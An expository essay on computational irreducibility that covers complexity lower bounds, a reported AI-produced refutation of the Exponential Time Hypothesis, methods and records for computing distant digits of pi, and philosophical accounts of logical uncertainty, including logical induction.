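The diagonal argument works because D can run any program it receives. Most problems of interest have no such ability built in, so to use the argument, a mathematician has to turn arbitrary programs into instances of the problem. The instances must also be small, because if a run of T steps becomes an instance of size T or more, a lower bound on the run gives no useful lower bound on the time needed to solve the instance.

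Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, notes that very few unconditional lower bounds exist, even for problems that seem far harder than the one he studies, and that a 1995 survey still largely describes the situation. For some natural problems that most researchers believe to be extremely hard, the bound he cites is n times the fourth root of log\* n, where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. Even for n = 10⁸⁰, log\* n is only 5 and its fourth root is about 1.5, so the bound is, up to a constant factor, little more than the time a machine needs to read its input.

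*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), by Ryan Williams of MIT, proves that any multitape Turing machine running for t steps can be simulated with only about √t cells of memory. This gives lower bounds on time because, by the hierarchy theorem for memory, some problems can be solved with n cells but not with substantially fewer. If a machine could solve such a problem in n^1.9 steps, Williams's method would solve it with roughly n^0.95 cells, which is too few. So some of these problems need essentially n² steps.

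Majumdar's preprint gives a bound of this strength for a problem that programmers face. A pushdown automaton has a finite set of states and a stack, and at each step it can put a symbol on top of the stack or take the top one off. It is a simple model of a program whose functions call one another, and software that checks programs for errors relies on it. The problem is to decide whether the automaton can get from one given state to another, starting and ending with an empty stack. The standard method takes about N³ steps for an automaton of size N. Majumdar proves that no multitape Turing machine can solve the problem in O(N^c) steps for any c below 2.

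He does this by packing a run of T steps into an automaton of size about √T. The address of one place in the run is about log T bits long. The automaton's states hold only half an address at a time, so roughly √T states are enough, and the stack helps check that the halves fit together. An algorithm that solved the problem in N^1.8 steps would therefore give the outcome of any T-step run in about T^0.9 steps. Every computation would then have a shortcut, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

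Here the lack of a general shortcut directly determines how much computation a practical question requires. But the hard instances are automata that encode long computations, and the proof doesn't show that the programs people write are equally hard to check. Both results are also about multitape Turing machines. It is still unknown whether Williams's simulation extends to more powerful models of computation.

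The same approach can't currently be applied to Rule 30 growing from a single black cell. The starting row is fixed and only n varies, so a program would have to be encoded in the choice of n, and nobody knows how to do that.

### What P versus NP would settle

P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution that quickly. Whether the two classes are the same is the central open question of complexity theory. Most researchers suspect that they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but Michael Sipser, who spent years on the problem in the 1980s, told the magazine that "there's no road map" to a proof.

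An answer to P versus NP would not decide whether Rule 30 is irreducible. Running the rule to row n takes about n² cell updates, which is already a fixed power of n, and the dispute is about whether n² can be reduced to something closer to n. The hierarchy theorem would hold even if P equaled NP, so universal machines would still have no general shortcut.

It could, however, make existing shortcuts much easier to find. A program below a certain length that prints the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column within a certain time may be hard to find, but anyone can check a candidate by running it. A proof below a certain length that the program is correct for every n may also be hard to find but can be checked easily. If P equalled NP and the method for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a mind that had the method could find these programs and proofs whenever they existed. If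 P and NP differ, no method can solve every NP problem efficiently, although a clever mind might still succeed in many cases. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers in meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how hard problems are, found that the difficulty of proving lower bounds is closely tied to the difficulty of spotting hidden patterns in data that look random.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

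Because proofs are scarce, complexity theorists often start from an unproved assumption and work out what would follow. One of the most influential is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each requiring at least one of three stated values to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) states it, the hypothesis is that for some constant c above 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor bounded by a power of the input's length. If this is true, better algorithms could reduce the exponent below n, but not as far as cn.

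On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted the hypothesis. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n/√log n). Since √log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c. The running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open.

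The proofs had unusually strong support for such new results, but the review was unfinished at the end of October. OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, which lets a computer verify each step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound, which would still refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people behind the hypothesis, agreed to examine the work with Williams. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they warned against treating their involvement as certification. In preprints from November, Strassle and Subercaseaux treat the refutation as a fact, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to papers that "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

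Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the speed-up to guess-and-check computations in general. If a machine makes up to t yes-or-no guesses in t steps, trying every combination takes about 2ᵗ runs. The two researchers cut the run into short stretches and list the ways the machine's heads could move between sections of tape from one stretch to the next. For each way, they turn the run into a set of linked conditions that the new algorithms can solve. The whole method takes 2^O(t/√log t) steps.

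The usual kind of diagonal argument could not have settled this question. Such arguments still hold if every machine can consult a device that answers certain questions in a single step. With some of these devices, the speed-up is provably impossible, so a proof that holds with every device can't establish it. If the speed-up is real, no such proof can rule it out either.

None of this makes 3-SAT easy in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that, according to one of the two original papers, the algorithm's bound beats trying all assignments only when the number of conditions exceeds 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, a number with 2,409 digits. The gain also doesn't extend to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* covers several problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The natural translation of these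 problems into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, which eliminates the gain.

If the refutation holds, it is a reason not to rely on failed searches, including Wolfram's. Paturi told AFP, in *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, that the hypothesis had guided much of the field's research for thirty years. Williams had been one of its best-known sceptics, but many of his colleagues built on it. Daniel Lokshtanov, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

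Majumdar accepts the refutation and says that any lower bounds for his pushdown problem that rest on the hypothesis are void. A different unproved hypothesis still implies that no method can do substantially better than N³. His own bound of nearly N² rests on the time hierarchy theorem and doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis.

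## The digits of pi as a test case

The digit of 1/7 in decimal place 10³⁰ is 8. The decimals repeat the block 142857 forever, and dividing 10³⁰ by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the digit is the fourth in the block. The decimals of pi never settle into a repeating block, and nobody knows the digit in that place. Pi's distant digits are therefore a popular example of facts that can be known only by computing them. They are also a good test of that idea, because in the 1990s mathematicians found a way to compute some of them without computing the earlier ones.

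### Computing every digit

Record computations use a series that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1988. Its first term alone gives

π ≈ 640320^(3/2) / (12 × 13,591,409) = 3.1415926535897342...

which is correct to 13 decimal places. Each further term adds about 14 correct digits, according to Plouffe (2022), in *A formula for the n'th digit of π and π^n*. A computation of 314 trillion digits therefore needs about 22 trillion terms.

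The computer first adds up the series using enormous whole numbers, then does a division and a square root on numbers trillions of digits long, so it doesn't find the digits one after another. Yee and Kondo's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* describes a 2013 computation in which adding up the series took 75 of the 94 days and the division took another 59 hours. Unlike Rule 30, pi has no natural order of steps, so it isn't obvious what "running the process step by step" would mean for its digits. The best available comparison is with the fastest known way to list them all. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, gives the running time of the Chudnovsky method for n digits as O(n(log n)³), so doubling the number of digits slightly more than doubles the time.

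The longest listing of pi so far has 314 trillion decimal digits. StorageReview, a website that tests computer hardware, produced it on a single server with two 192-core processors and forty solid-state drives of 61.44 terabytes each. The computation ran for just under 110 days, from 31 July to 18 November 2025. It used 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $517 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at its peak filled 1.6 petabytes of disk.

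The previous record was 300 trillion digits. Numberworld's *News (2025)* (2025) reports that that computation took 225 days, including about 50 lost to problems such as power cuts and unreliable air conditioning. Guinness recognised the new record in June 2026. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the correct figure of 314 trillion digits, but its headline mistakenly refers to the "340 trillionth digit". No larger computation appears to have followed.

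### Reaching one digit directly

Before the mid-1990s, mathematicians thought that finding a distant digit of a number like pi by itself was either impossible or as hard as computing the whole number to that point, according to Plouffe (1996), in *On the computation of the nth decimal digit of various transcendental numbers*. Simon Plouffe had helped to overturn this view. With David Bailey and Peter Borwein, he discovered a formula that the three published in 1997:

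π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe (BBP) formula gives digits of pi in hexadecimal, or base 16, which uses the letters A to F for the values 10 to 15. To find the fourth hexadecimal digit after the point, we multiply pi by 16³, or 4,096, which moves the point three places to the right and puts the digit we want immediately after it. In decimal, the result is 12867.963..., and the whole-number part contains only earlier digits. Multiplying the fraction 0.963... by 16 gives 15.4..., so the digit is 15, or F. StorageReview's *Benchmark Validation File*, which lists samples of the record digits, confirms that the hexadecimal expansion begins 3.243F.

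This calculation used a known value of pi, but the BBP formula makes that unnecessary. After multiplying the formula by 16³, we need only the fractional part of the total, so we can throw away the whole-number part of every term as we go. For example, 4096/5 is 819 with a remainder of 1, so only 1/5 matters. Keeping just the remainders gives this sum:

| k | Terms after multiplying by 16³ | Fractions that remain | Total |
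|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4·4096/1 − 2·4096/4 − 4096/5 − 4096/6 | −1/5 − 4/6 | −0.8667 |
| 1 | 4·256/9 − 2·256/12 − 256/13 − 256/14 | 7/9 − 8/12 − 9/13 − 4/14 | −0.8669 |
| 2 | 4·16/17 − 2·16/20 − 16/21 − 16/22 | 13/17 − 12/20 − 16/21 − 16/22 | −1.3245 |
| 3 | 4/25 − 2/28 − 1/29 − 1/30 | 4/25 − 2/28 − 1/29 − 1/30 | 0.0208 |
| 4 and above | very small | very small | 0.0008 |

The total is −3.0365. Whole numbers don't matter, so we can add 4 to get 0.9635, the same fraction as before. We never needed the digits 2, 4 and 3.

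For the billionth digit, we would multiply by 16 to the power 999,999,999, which has more than a billion decimal digits. We can find its remainder without writing it out, by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time. In the same way, we can find the last two digits of 3¹⁶ by squaring 3 four times and keeping only the last two digits at each step. Each fraction takes about 30 squarings and at most about 30 other multiplications, and the numbers stay short throughout.

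Rounding errors can produce a wrong digit. In *Distant decimals of π*, Bertot, Rideau and Théry (2017) guard against this with a version of the method written in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their version computes a lower and an upper estimate and returns a digit only if both agree on it. The estimates might disagree if the digit came just before a long run of 0s or Fs, and the computation would then need more precision. The researchers formally proved the method correct and used it to find that the billionth hexadecimal digit is 8. The calculation took 19 hours on four processor cores.

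People who set records for pi use the BBP formula to check their results. Under the rules in Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a single full computation is enough for a record if the BBP formula confirms its last hexadecimal digits. The full computation ends with a step that carries earlier errors through to the last digits, so a match there is good evidence that all the digits are correct. For the 300-trillion-digit record, this check took 6.14 hours.

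### Skipping the digits but not the work

*The Two Quadrillionth Bit of π is 0!* (Sze, 2010) describes a much longer calculation using a faster formula of the same type, discovered by Fabrice Bellard. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, or binary digits. Tsz-Wo Sze, who worked at Yahoo, used spare time on a cluster of 1,000 machines to add about 1.4 quadrillion terms. The calculation took 23 days and used 503 years of processor time.

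StorageReview's 314 trillion decimal digits amount to about 1.04 quadrillion bits. Fifteen years earlier, Sze had reached a bit roughly twice as far out, but he computed only 256 bits and skipped almost all the earlier ones. An older project, PiHex, had reached the quadrillionth bit in 2000 using idle time on 1,734 machines in 56 countries. StorageReview's listing was the first long enough to include that bit, because the earlier record of 300 trillion decimal digits stopped just short of it. Daisuke Takahashi, of the University of Tsukuba, has since computed the 100 quadrillionth hexadecimal digit.

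Sze's processor times show how the work grows with the position of the bit:

| Position of the bit | Processor time |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21 hours |
| 100 billion | 11 to 12 days |
| 1 trillion | 121 days |
| 10 trillion | 4 years |
| 100 trillion | 37 to 40 years |
| 1 quadrillion | 248 to 283 years |
| 2 quadrillion | 503 to 582 years |

Going ten times as far takes roughly ten times as long, because the number of terms whose remainders the computer must find is proportional to n. Each term also takes slightly longer as n grows, because the numbers in it have more digits. The increase from 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion is smaller partly because Sze computed fewer bits at 1 quadrillion, up to 288 instead of 1,024.

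The BBP formula therefore lets people skip the earlier digits, but the work still grows roughly in proportion to n. The Chudnovsky method finds all n digits with work that grows only slightly faster, by a few factors of log n. The BBP formula isn't a shortcut if a shortcut has to save more than that. It still saves a lot of time and memory in practice. A check takes hours, while the full computation takes months, and the memory needed for one distant bit grows only with the number of digits in n. StorageReview needed 1.6 petabytes because its method has to keep all the digits.

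Whether pi's bits count as irreducible therefore depends on the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition requires every method to produce something close to the earlier results along the way. Pi's bits appear to fail this test, because there is no evident way to read the earlier bits from the remainders in a BBP calculation. If irreducibility only requires the work to keep growing with n, pi's bits could qualify, since the work grows with n in every known method.

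### Decimal digits

The BBP formula works in base 16 because multiplying by a power of 16 cancels the powers of 16 in its denominators. A power of 10 cancels only some of them, and the remainders in many of the other terms become too long to compute with efficiently. We also can't convert a single distant hexadecimal digit into a decimal one, because each distant decimal digit depends on all the hexadecimal digits before it.

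In 1996 Plouffe found a different method that works in any base. He started from another series for pi, whose denominators have only small prime factors. A fraction with such a denominator splits into fractions with small denominators. For example, 1/15 = 2/3 + 2/5 − 1, and we can ignore whole numbers, so 2/3 + 2/5 can replace 1/15. The same method of keeping remainders then works with powers of 10. It needs so little memory that Plouffe thought a small pocket calculator could find the millionth digit, but the time to find the nth digit grows like n³(log n)³.

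Bellard reduced this to O(n²) in 1997. Xavier Gourdon later improved it with a related method that, according to Plouffe, can reach the four millionth digit in hours. Even so, n² soon becomes much larger than n(log n)³, the time it takes to compute all the digits up to the nth. For the trillionth digit, ignoring constant factors, n² is 10²⁴ and n(log n)³ is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Bellard's method uses much less memory, but the fastest way to find a distant decimal digit of pi is still to compute the digits before it as well.

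A formula for a digit of pi saves work only if evaluating it takes little computation. Plouffe's 2022 paper gives an explicit formula for the nth decimal digit, but it uses the nth Bernoulli number, one of a sequence of fractions that become very hard to compute as n grows. The largest Bernoulli number anyone had computed was the 100 millionth, so the formula could reach only the 100 millionth digit. One way of computing Bernoulli numbers even requires an accurate value of pi.

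### Lower bounds for the digits

Mathematicians haven't proved that distant digits have to take this much work. Datta and Pratap (2018), in *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers*, studied irrational algebraic numbers, such as the square root of 2, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. They could not prove a non-trivial lower bound on the work needed to find the bits of any such number. They did prove one for some specially chosen fractions, but it rules out only very limited kinds of circuits. The bits of a fraction are the easiest to compute because they eventually repeat.

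Pi isn't algebraic, so it needs separate treatment. Datta and Pratap's result for pi is an upper bound on how hard its bits are to compute. It also helps explain why we shouldn't expect an easy proof that the bits are irreducible.

Complexity theory measures the size of a question by its length. The number 10³⁰ takes 100 bits to write, so a method that ran in the cube of the question's length would find the corresponding bit of pi in about a million steps, while the BBP formula needs more than 10³⁰. Datta and Pratap place the problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of problems that a machine could solve if it could count the solutions to puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, and then use those counts to set up further puzzles. Every problem in this family is also in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve using an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's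 length, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

Suppose someone proved that finding the nth bit of pi takes at least about n steps, or even √n. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of digits in n, so the problem would lie outside P. But it would still lie inside PSPACE, so the proof would also show that P and PSPACE are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Proving that the bits of pi are irreducible in this strong sense is therefore at least as hard as proving that the two classes differ.

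The evidence for irreducibility is therefore that mathematicians have studied pi for centuries without finding a method whose work grows much more slowly than n. This is better evidence than the failed searches for a shortcut for Rule 30, since far more people have studied pi. But the BBP formula uses only a few simple fractions, and nobody found it until the 1990s, so there could be another formula that saves much more work.

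### How far the known methods reach

Sze's longest computation covered about 4 trillion places per year of processor time. At that rate, a billion similar processors could compute a binary digit near place 10²³ in a century. Storage limits the computation of decimal digits at about the same point. StorageReview's computation needed about five bytes of disk per digit. If everyone on Earth contributed one 61-terabyte drive, and someone could connect them all, the drives would have room to compute about 10²³ decimal digits. Reaching place 10³⁰ would take about ten million drives per person, so until there is a better method, people can only guess that digit.

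Computing the bit in place 10¹⁰⁰ would take about 2.5 × 10⁸⁷ years of processor time at Sze's rate. The real figure would be a few hundred times higher, because the numbers in each term would be more than 300 bits long, too long for the processor to handle in a single operation. The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom were a processor as fast as Sze's, the computation would still take around six billion years, nearly half the age of the universe.

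Real processors are much larger than atoms. If each needed 10²² atoms, which is less than a gram of silicon, all the matter in the visible universe would make 10⁵⁸ of them. If they ran for the age of the universe, they would reach roughly the 10⁷⁸th binary digit of pi.

These figures are rough and based on the speed of 2010 processors. Because the work grows roughly in proportion to n, a machine a thousand times faster could reach a digit position only about a thousand times further out.

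The decimal digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ is much further out of reach. There aren't enough atoms in the observable universe to store the digits before it, and Bellard's method would take about 10²⁰⁰ steps. If there were a processor for every atom, and each had taken a billion steps a second since the universe began, they would have completed only about 10¹⁰⁶ steps in total.

A new formula could help far more than faster hardware. If the work to compute the bit at place n grew like √n, the work now needed for place 10²³ would be enough for about place 10⁴⁶. No known theorem rules out such a formula.

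## What it is rational to believe before computing

Someone who has to bet on the digit of pi in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ can't compute it, but can still bet sensibly. There are ten candidates and nobody knows a reason to favour any of them, so it seems right to give each a 10% chance. But standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a rational person to be certain of the right digit already.

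### Savage's digit

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi can obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Suppose naming the digit correctly wins $100. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $10 on average. Computing the digit first makes the $100 certain, so the computation adds at most $90, and anyone who would have to spend more than that on it should guess. This advice can't come from the standard theory, because a person who obeyed that theory would already be certain of the right digit, and the computation would be worth nothing to her.

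This follows from three rules that Pettigrew (2020) states in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*: a logical truth has probability 1, a logical falsehood has probability 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability that both are true. So if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. Its probability must then be at least as high as that of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If the claim is false, its denial has probability 1 for the same reason, so the claim has probability 0. A probability of 10% is therefore wrong whatever the digit is.

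Philosophers often defend the rules by arguing that people who break them will accept bets that are bound to lose. Someone who gives a 10% probability to the claim that the digit is 7 should be willing to pay $9 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. If the digit is 3, that bet loses in every logically possible world, so the buyer has agreed to a certain loss.

Another defence is based on accuracy. A common way to score a set of probabilities is to square the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and add up the results, so lower scores are better. Giving 10% to each of the ten digits scores 0.9² for the right digit and 0.1² for each of the nine wrong ones, a total of 0.90. Being certain of the right digit scores 0. Since the right digit is the same in every logically possible world, being certain of it is more accurate in all of them.

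These arguments seem to require logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Real people have logical uncertainty, which means they are unsure about facts that follow from what they already know but that they haven't worked out. Mathematicians are uncertain in this way about famous conjectures. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but probability theory gave them no way to work out how much more confident to be.

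The forum post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* doubts that logical uncertainty poses any special puzzle. It treats a bet on whether the digit of pi in place 10¹⁰⁰ is odd like a bet on a coin, and gives it a probability of one half. This seems right for a single bet, since a coin that has already landed also has a definite side up. But reasoning can settle a digit of pi, whereas it can't reveal how a hidden coin landed, and a theory of logical uncertainty has to explain how beliefs should change as that reasoning proceeds.

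### The possibilities a person has left

In 1950, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker consistency requirement for limited reasoners. He allowed a person's probabilities to change through thinking alone. Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who checks the formula known as Peirce's law with a four-row truth table. The student can reasonably start out unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true, although nothing in the outside world has changed.

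The philosopher Ian Hacking offered a more general repair in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967. Both defences of the standard rules compare a person's beliefs with alternatives across every logically possible world. Hacking proposed comparing them across the worlds that are possible for that person, those she hasn't yet ruled out by observation or thought. Some of these worlds are logically impossible. For example, a person who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled out a world with finitely many.

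Pettigrew shows that both arguments then support a weaker rule, which he calls Personal Probabilism. Under this rule, there must be some way to weight the remaining worlds, with the weights adding up to 1, so that a person's probability for each claim is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Someone who hasn't computed the digit of pi has ten kinds of world left, one for each digit. Equal weights give each digit a probability of 10%. This no longer guarantees a loss, because for all she knows a bet on 7 might win, and no other set of probabilities is more accurate in all ten cases. Certainty that the digit is 7 has an inaccuracy score of 0 if it is 7 and 2 if it isn't, which averages 1.8 over the ten cases, compared with 0.90 for equal weights.

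The rule becomes stricter as a person learns more. Pettigrew imagines someone with opinions about A, B and a third sentence, which means "A or B", though she hasn't noticed this. As far as she knows, each sentence could be true or false independently of the others, so all eight combinations are possible and any probabilities are allowed. She may even think the third sentence less likely than A. Once she sees what it means, only four combinations are left, and the third sentence's probability must be at least as high as A's and B's, and no higher than their sum. If she then works out that A and B can't both be true, three combinations are left, and the probability must equal the sum.

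When a combination is ruled out, the weights of the others grow in proportion. Suppose the person gives A a probability of 1/4, B 2/3 and "A or B" 3/4. Her weights must then be 2/12 for both, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If a truth table shows that A and B aren't both true, the weight for both falls to zero. The remaining weights become 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10, so A falls to 10%, B to 60% and "A or B" to 70%. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update differently is vulnerable to bets that lose in every world she has left.

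Sinan Dogramaci, the philosopher who wrote *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, worries that a rule like this is empty, since for any claim, there might be somebody who hasn't ruled it out. Pettigrew replies that this wouldn't leave each person free to doubt everything. He has derived some laws of logic many times while teaching, so it would be irrational for him to doubt them, even if there is no law that everyone must be certain of.

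Critics might also complain that the old problem returns in a new form. The rule requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in all her remaining worlds, and she might not realise that something is true in all of them. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because she rules out worlds by thinking, and she would notice. This seems too hasty, since a person who ruled out nine of the ten digits on nine different days could fail to notice that only one was left. But noticing would take her almost no effort, so the requirement is a small one.

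### What a calculation is worth

If ignorance of logic can be rational, someone might never bother to reason at all. Hacking saw that a theorem published by Good, also in 1967, addresses this problem. According to the theorem, free information received before a decision never lowers the expected value of the choice a person will make, as long as she updates properly, and raises it if the information might change her choice.

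On Pettigrew's account, a person should work something out if she expects the improvement to her decision to be worth more than the time and effort of working it out. In Savage's bet, the improvement is the $90.

The same rule applies to partial answers. Suppose a quick method could reveal only whether the digit was odd or even. Five candidates would remain, so a guess would win one time in five. The bet would be worth $20 instead of $10, so the answer would be worth $10. Learning whether the digit is a 7 is worth the same. One time in ten it is, and she wins $100 for certain. Otherwise she guesses among the nine remaining digits. Each case contributes $10 to her expected winnings, for a total of $20.

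The value of computing a digit also depends on the decision at hand. A person offered a free ticket that pays $100 if the digit is a 7 should take it whatever she believes, so computing the digit first is worth nothing. If the ticket costs $50 and she thinks 7 has only a 10% chance, she should refuse it. Computing the digit first would give her a 10% chance of a $50 profit, so it would be worth $5.

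Real computations can be judged in the same way. The electricity for StorageReview's 314 trillion digits of pi would cost about $517. If nobody had published the digits and a person could win a prize only by naming the last one, a guess would have a one in ten chance of winning. Computing the digit would add the other nine tenths, so the electricity would be worth paying for only if the prize were above about $574. Including the server and its forty drives would raise that figure a great deal.

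People also value knowledge for its own sake. Under a version of Good's theorem for accuracy, a person should expect free information to make her beliefs more accurate. Computing the digit would improve her score from 0.90 to 0. How much money that improvement is worth depends on how much she cares about being right, which the theorem doesn't determine.

What a reasoner ought to know depends on how much effort it takes her to work it out. Pettigrew has worked through the derivation of de Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", a hundred times, so he would be irrational to doubt them, but a beginner who finds the derivation hard might not be. By the same reasoning, a faster mind should work out more things than a slower one, since each takes it less effort.

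The rule is harder to apply when nobody can predict how much work a computation will take. A mathematician who sets out to prove a conjecture may need a week or a lifetime, or may be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Estimating the benefit can also take a lot of work, so she has to decide whether even the estimate is worth making. Pettigrew's rule involves comparing the work with the benefit, but it doesn't include an easy way to estimate either.

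### Whether an ideal reasoner would know everything that follows

Declan Smithies argues in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, and that everyday judgements support this requirement. In his account, the logical fact itself justifies belief in a logical truth, regardless of what a person has experienced or how she thinks. A person who hasn't found the proof of a theorem therefore already has a reason to believe it, and falls short of the ideal if she doesn't. He allows that even an ideal reasoner may be ignorant about the physical world.

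Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an agent could reason instantly and without using any resources, the rule of weighing benefits against resources used would require it to learn every logical truth. It could still rationally remain ignorant of facts it had to observe, because observation would use resources. A superintelligence would be much less powerful than this ideal agent. A physical mind needs time and energy for each step, so the argument doesn't require it to know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi.

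Mattias Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an ideally rational agent need not be certain of every logical truth. Suppose an agent that never makes mistakes computes a digit correctly, then receives strong but misleading evidence that its processor has been making errors. If it proportions its beliefs to the evidence, it should become less sure of the digit, and staying certain seems dogmatic. Skipper argues that Smithies's defense of staying certain leads the agent to irrational beliefs about itself.

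This objection matters for machines because they make mistakes. People who set records for pi check their final digits with a separate formula, which suggests they don't treat a finished computation as certain.

The opposite objection is that Hacking's repair is too lenient. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) describe Savage's challenge as the problem of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They start from a betting game invented by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person names a fair price for a quantity and an opponent can buy or sell at that price. If the quantity is a mathematical constant, naming any price other than its exact value exposes the person to a certain loss.

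One solution is to relax the requirement that anyone with opinions about A and B also have opinions about combinations of them. Another is Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds some of the evidence from the statistician. Seidenfeld and colleagues connect this with failing to use all the evidence one has. The same complaint applies to Savage's bettor. She knows the definition of pi, which determines the digit, so she seems to be ignoring something she knows when she gives each digit a probability of 10%.

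Their own proposal is to keep the strict standard and measure how badly a person violates it. The rate of incoherence is, roughly, the loss an opponent could guarantee that person, relative to the money at stake. It can rank beliefs that all violate the standard. Someone who gives 10% to each digit is incoherent, but less so than someone who gives 90% to a wrong digit.

Pettigrew's account suggests the reply that, although the definition of pi settles the digit, the person can't use it to choose between the ten candidates until she has done the computation, and that only an opponent who has done it can guarantee her a loss. Much of the dispute is about whether to call her rational but ignorant or slightly incoherent. Either way, she should compute the digit if doing so takes little effort, and otherwise she shouldn't bet heavily on a 7.

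### Pricing claims before anyone proves them

Hacking's repair has a more practical weakness. It lets a person give 10% to every digit, but it also lets her give 90% to a 7 for no reason, since those weights add up to 1 as well. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about relaxing the standard rules in general, because it leaves open what probabilities people should have before they find a proof. Their answer, logical induction, judges a reasoner by how its beliefs perform over an endless series of questions. It works like a stock market:

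1. A slow deductive process proves theorems and adds them to a growing list.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it needs for day n is at most some fixed power of n.
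4. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit over time while never risking more than some fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

Some sentences may never be proved or refuted, so shares in them may never pay out. The definition therefore uses every valuation of a trader's shares that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit in all of these valuations while its gains exceed any limit in some of them.

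This weakens the standard demand that nobody should be able to guarantee a person a loss. The standard demand covers every possible opponent, including one who knows all the digits of pi, while this version covers only opponents with efficient strategies. Some of these opponents will have the right answer to a particular question built in, just as some program prints the right digit of pi for place 10³⁰. But an opponent with a finite table of answers can profit from only finitely many questions, so its gains are limited.

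Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can carry out such a procedure. Each day, their algorithm adds one more trader from a list of all the efficient traders. It caps each trader's losses and combines the traders into one giant trader. It then looks for prices at which the giant trader can make almost nothing. If the giant trader buys a share at the current price, the algorithm raises the price until the trader stops buying or the price reaches $1, where buying can't bring a profit. If the giant trader sells, the algorithm lowers the price in the same way.

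Even simple trades push the prices toward logical consistency. Suppose a program returns a single number, and the market prices "the program returns 0" at 70 cents and "the program returns 1" at 60 cents. At most one of these can be true. A trader who sells a share of each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, without running the program. If such prices kept appearing for one program after another, the trader could repeat the trade forever. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the sum of the two prices at or below about $1, often long before it could run the programs.

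### Why late digits get 10%

The same reasoning applies to the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7". Suppose its price on day n kept returning to 12 cents or more as n grew. A trader could sell a share each time, collecting at least $12 per hundred shares. If about one in ten of those digits was a 7, it would pay out about $10 per hundred. It could reduce its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle earlier bets before making new ones. Its profits of about $2 per hundred shares would grow without limit, which can't happen with a logical inductor.

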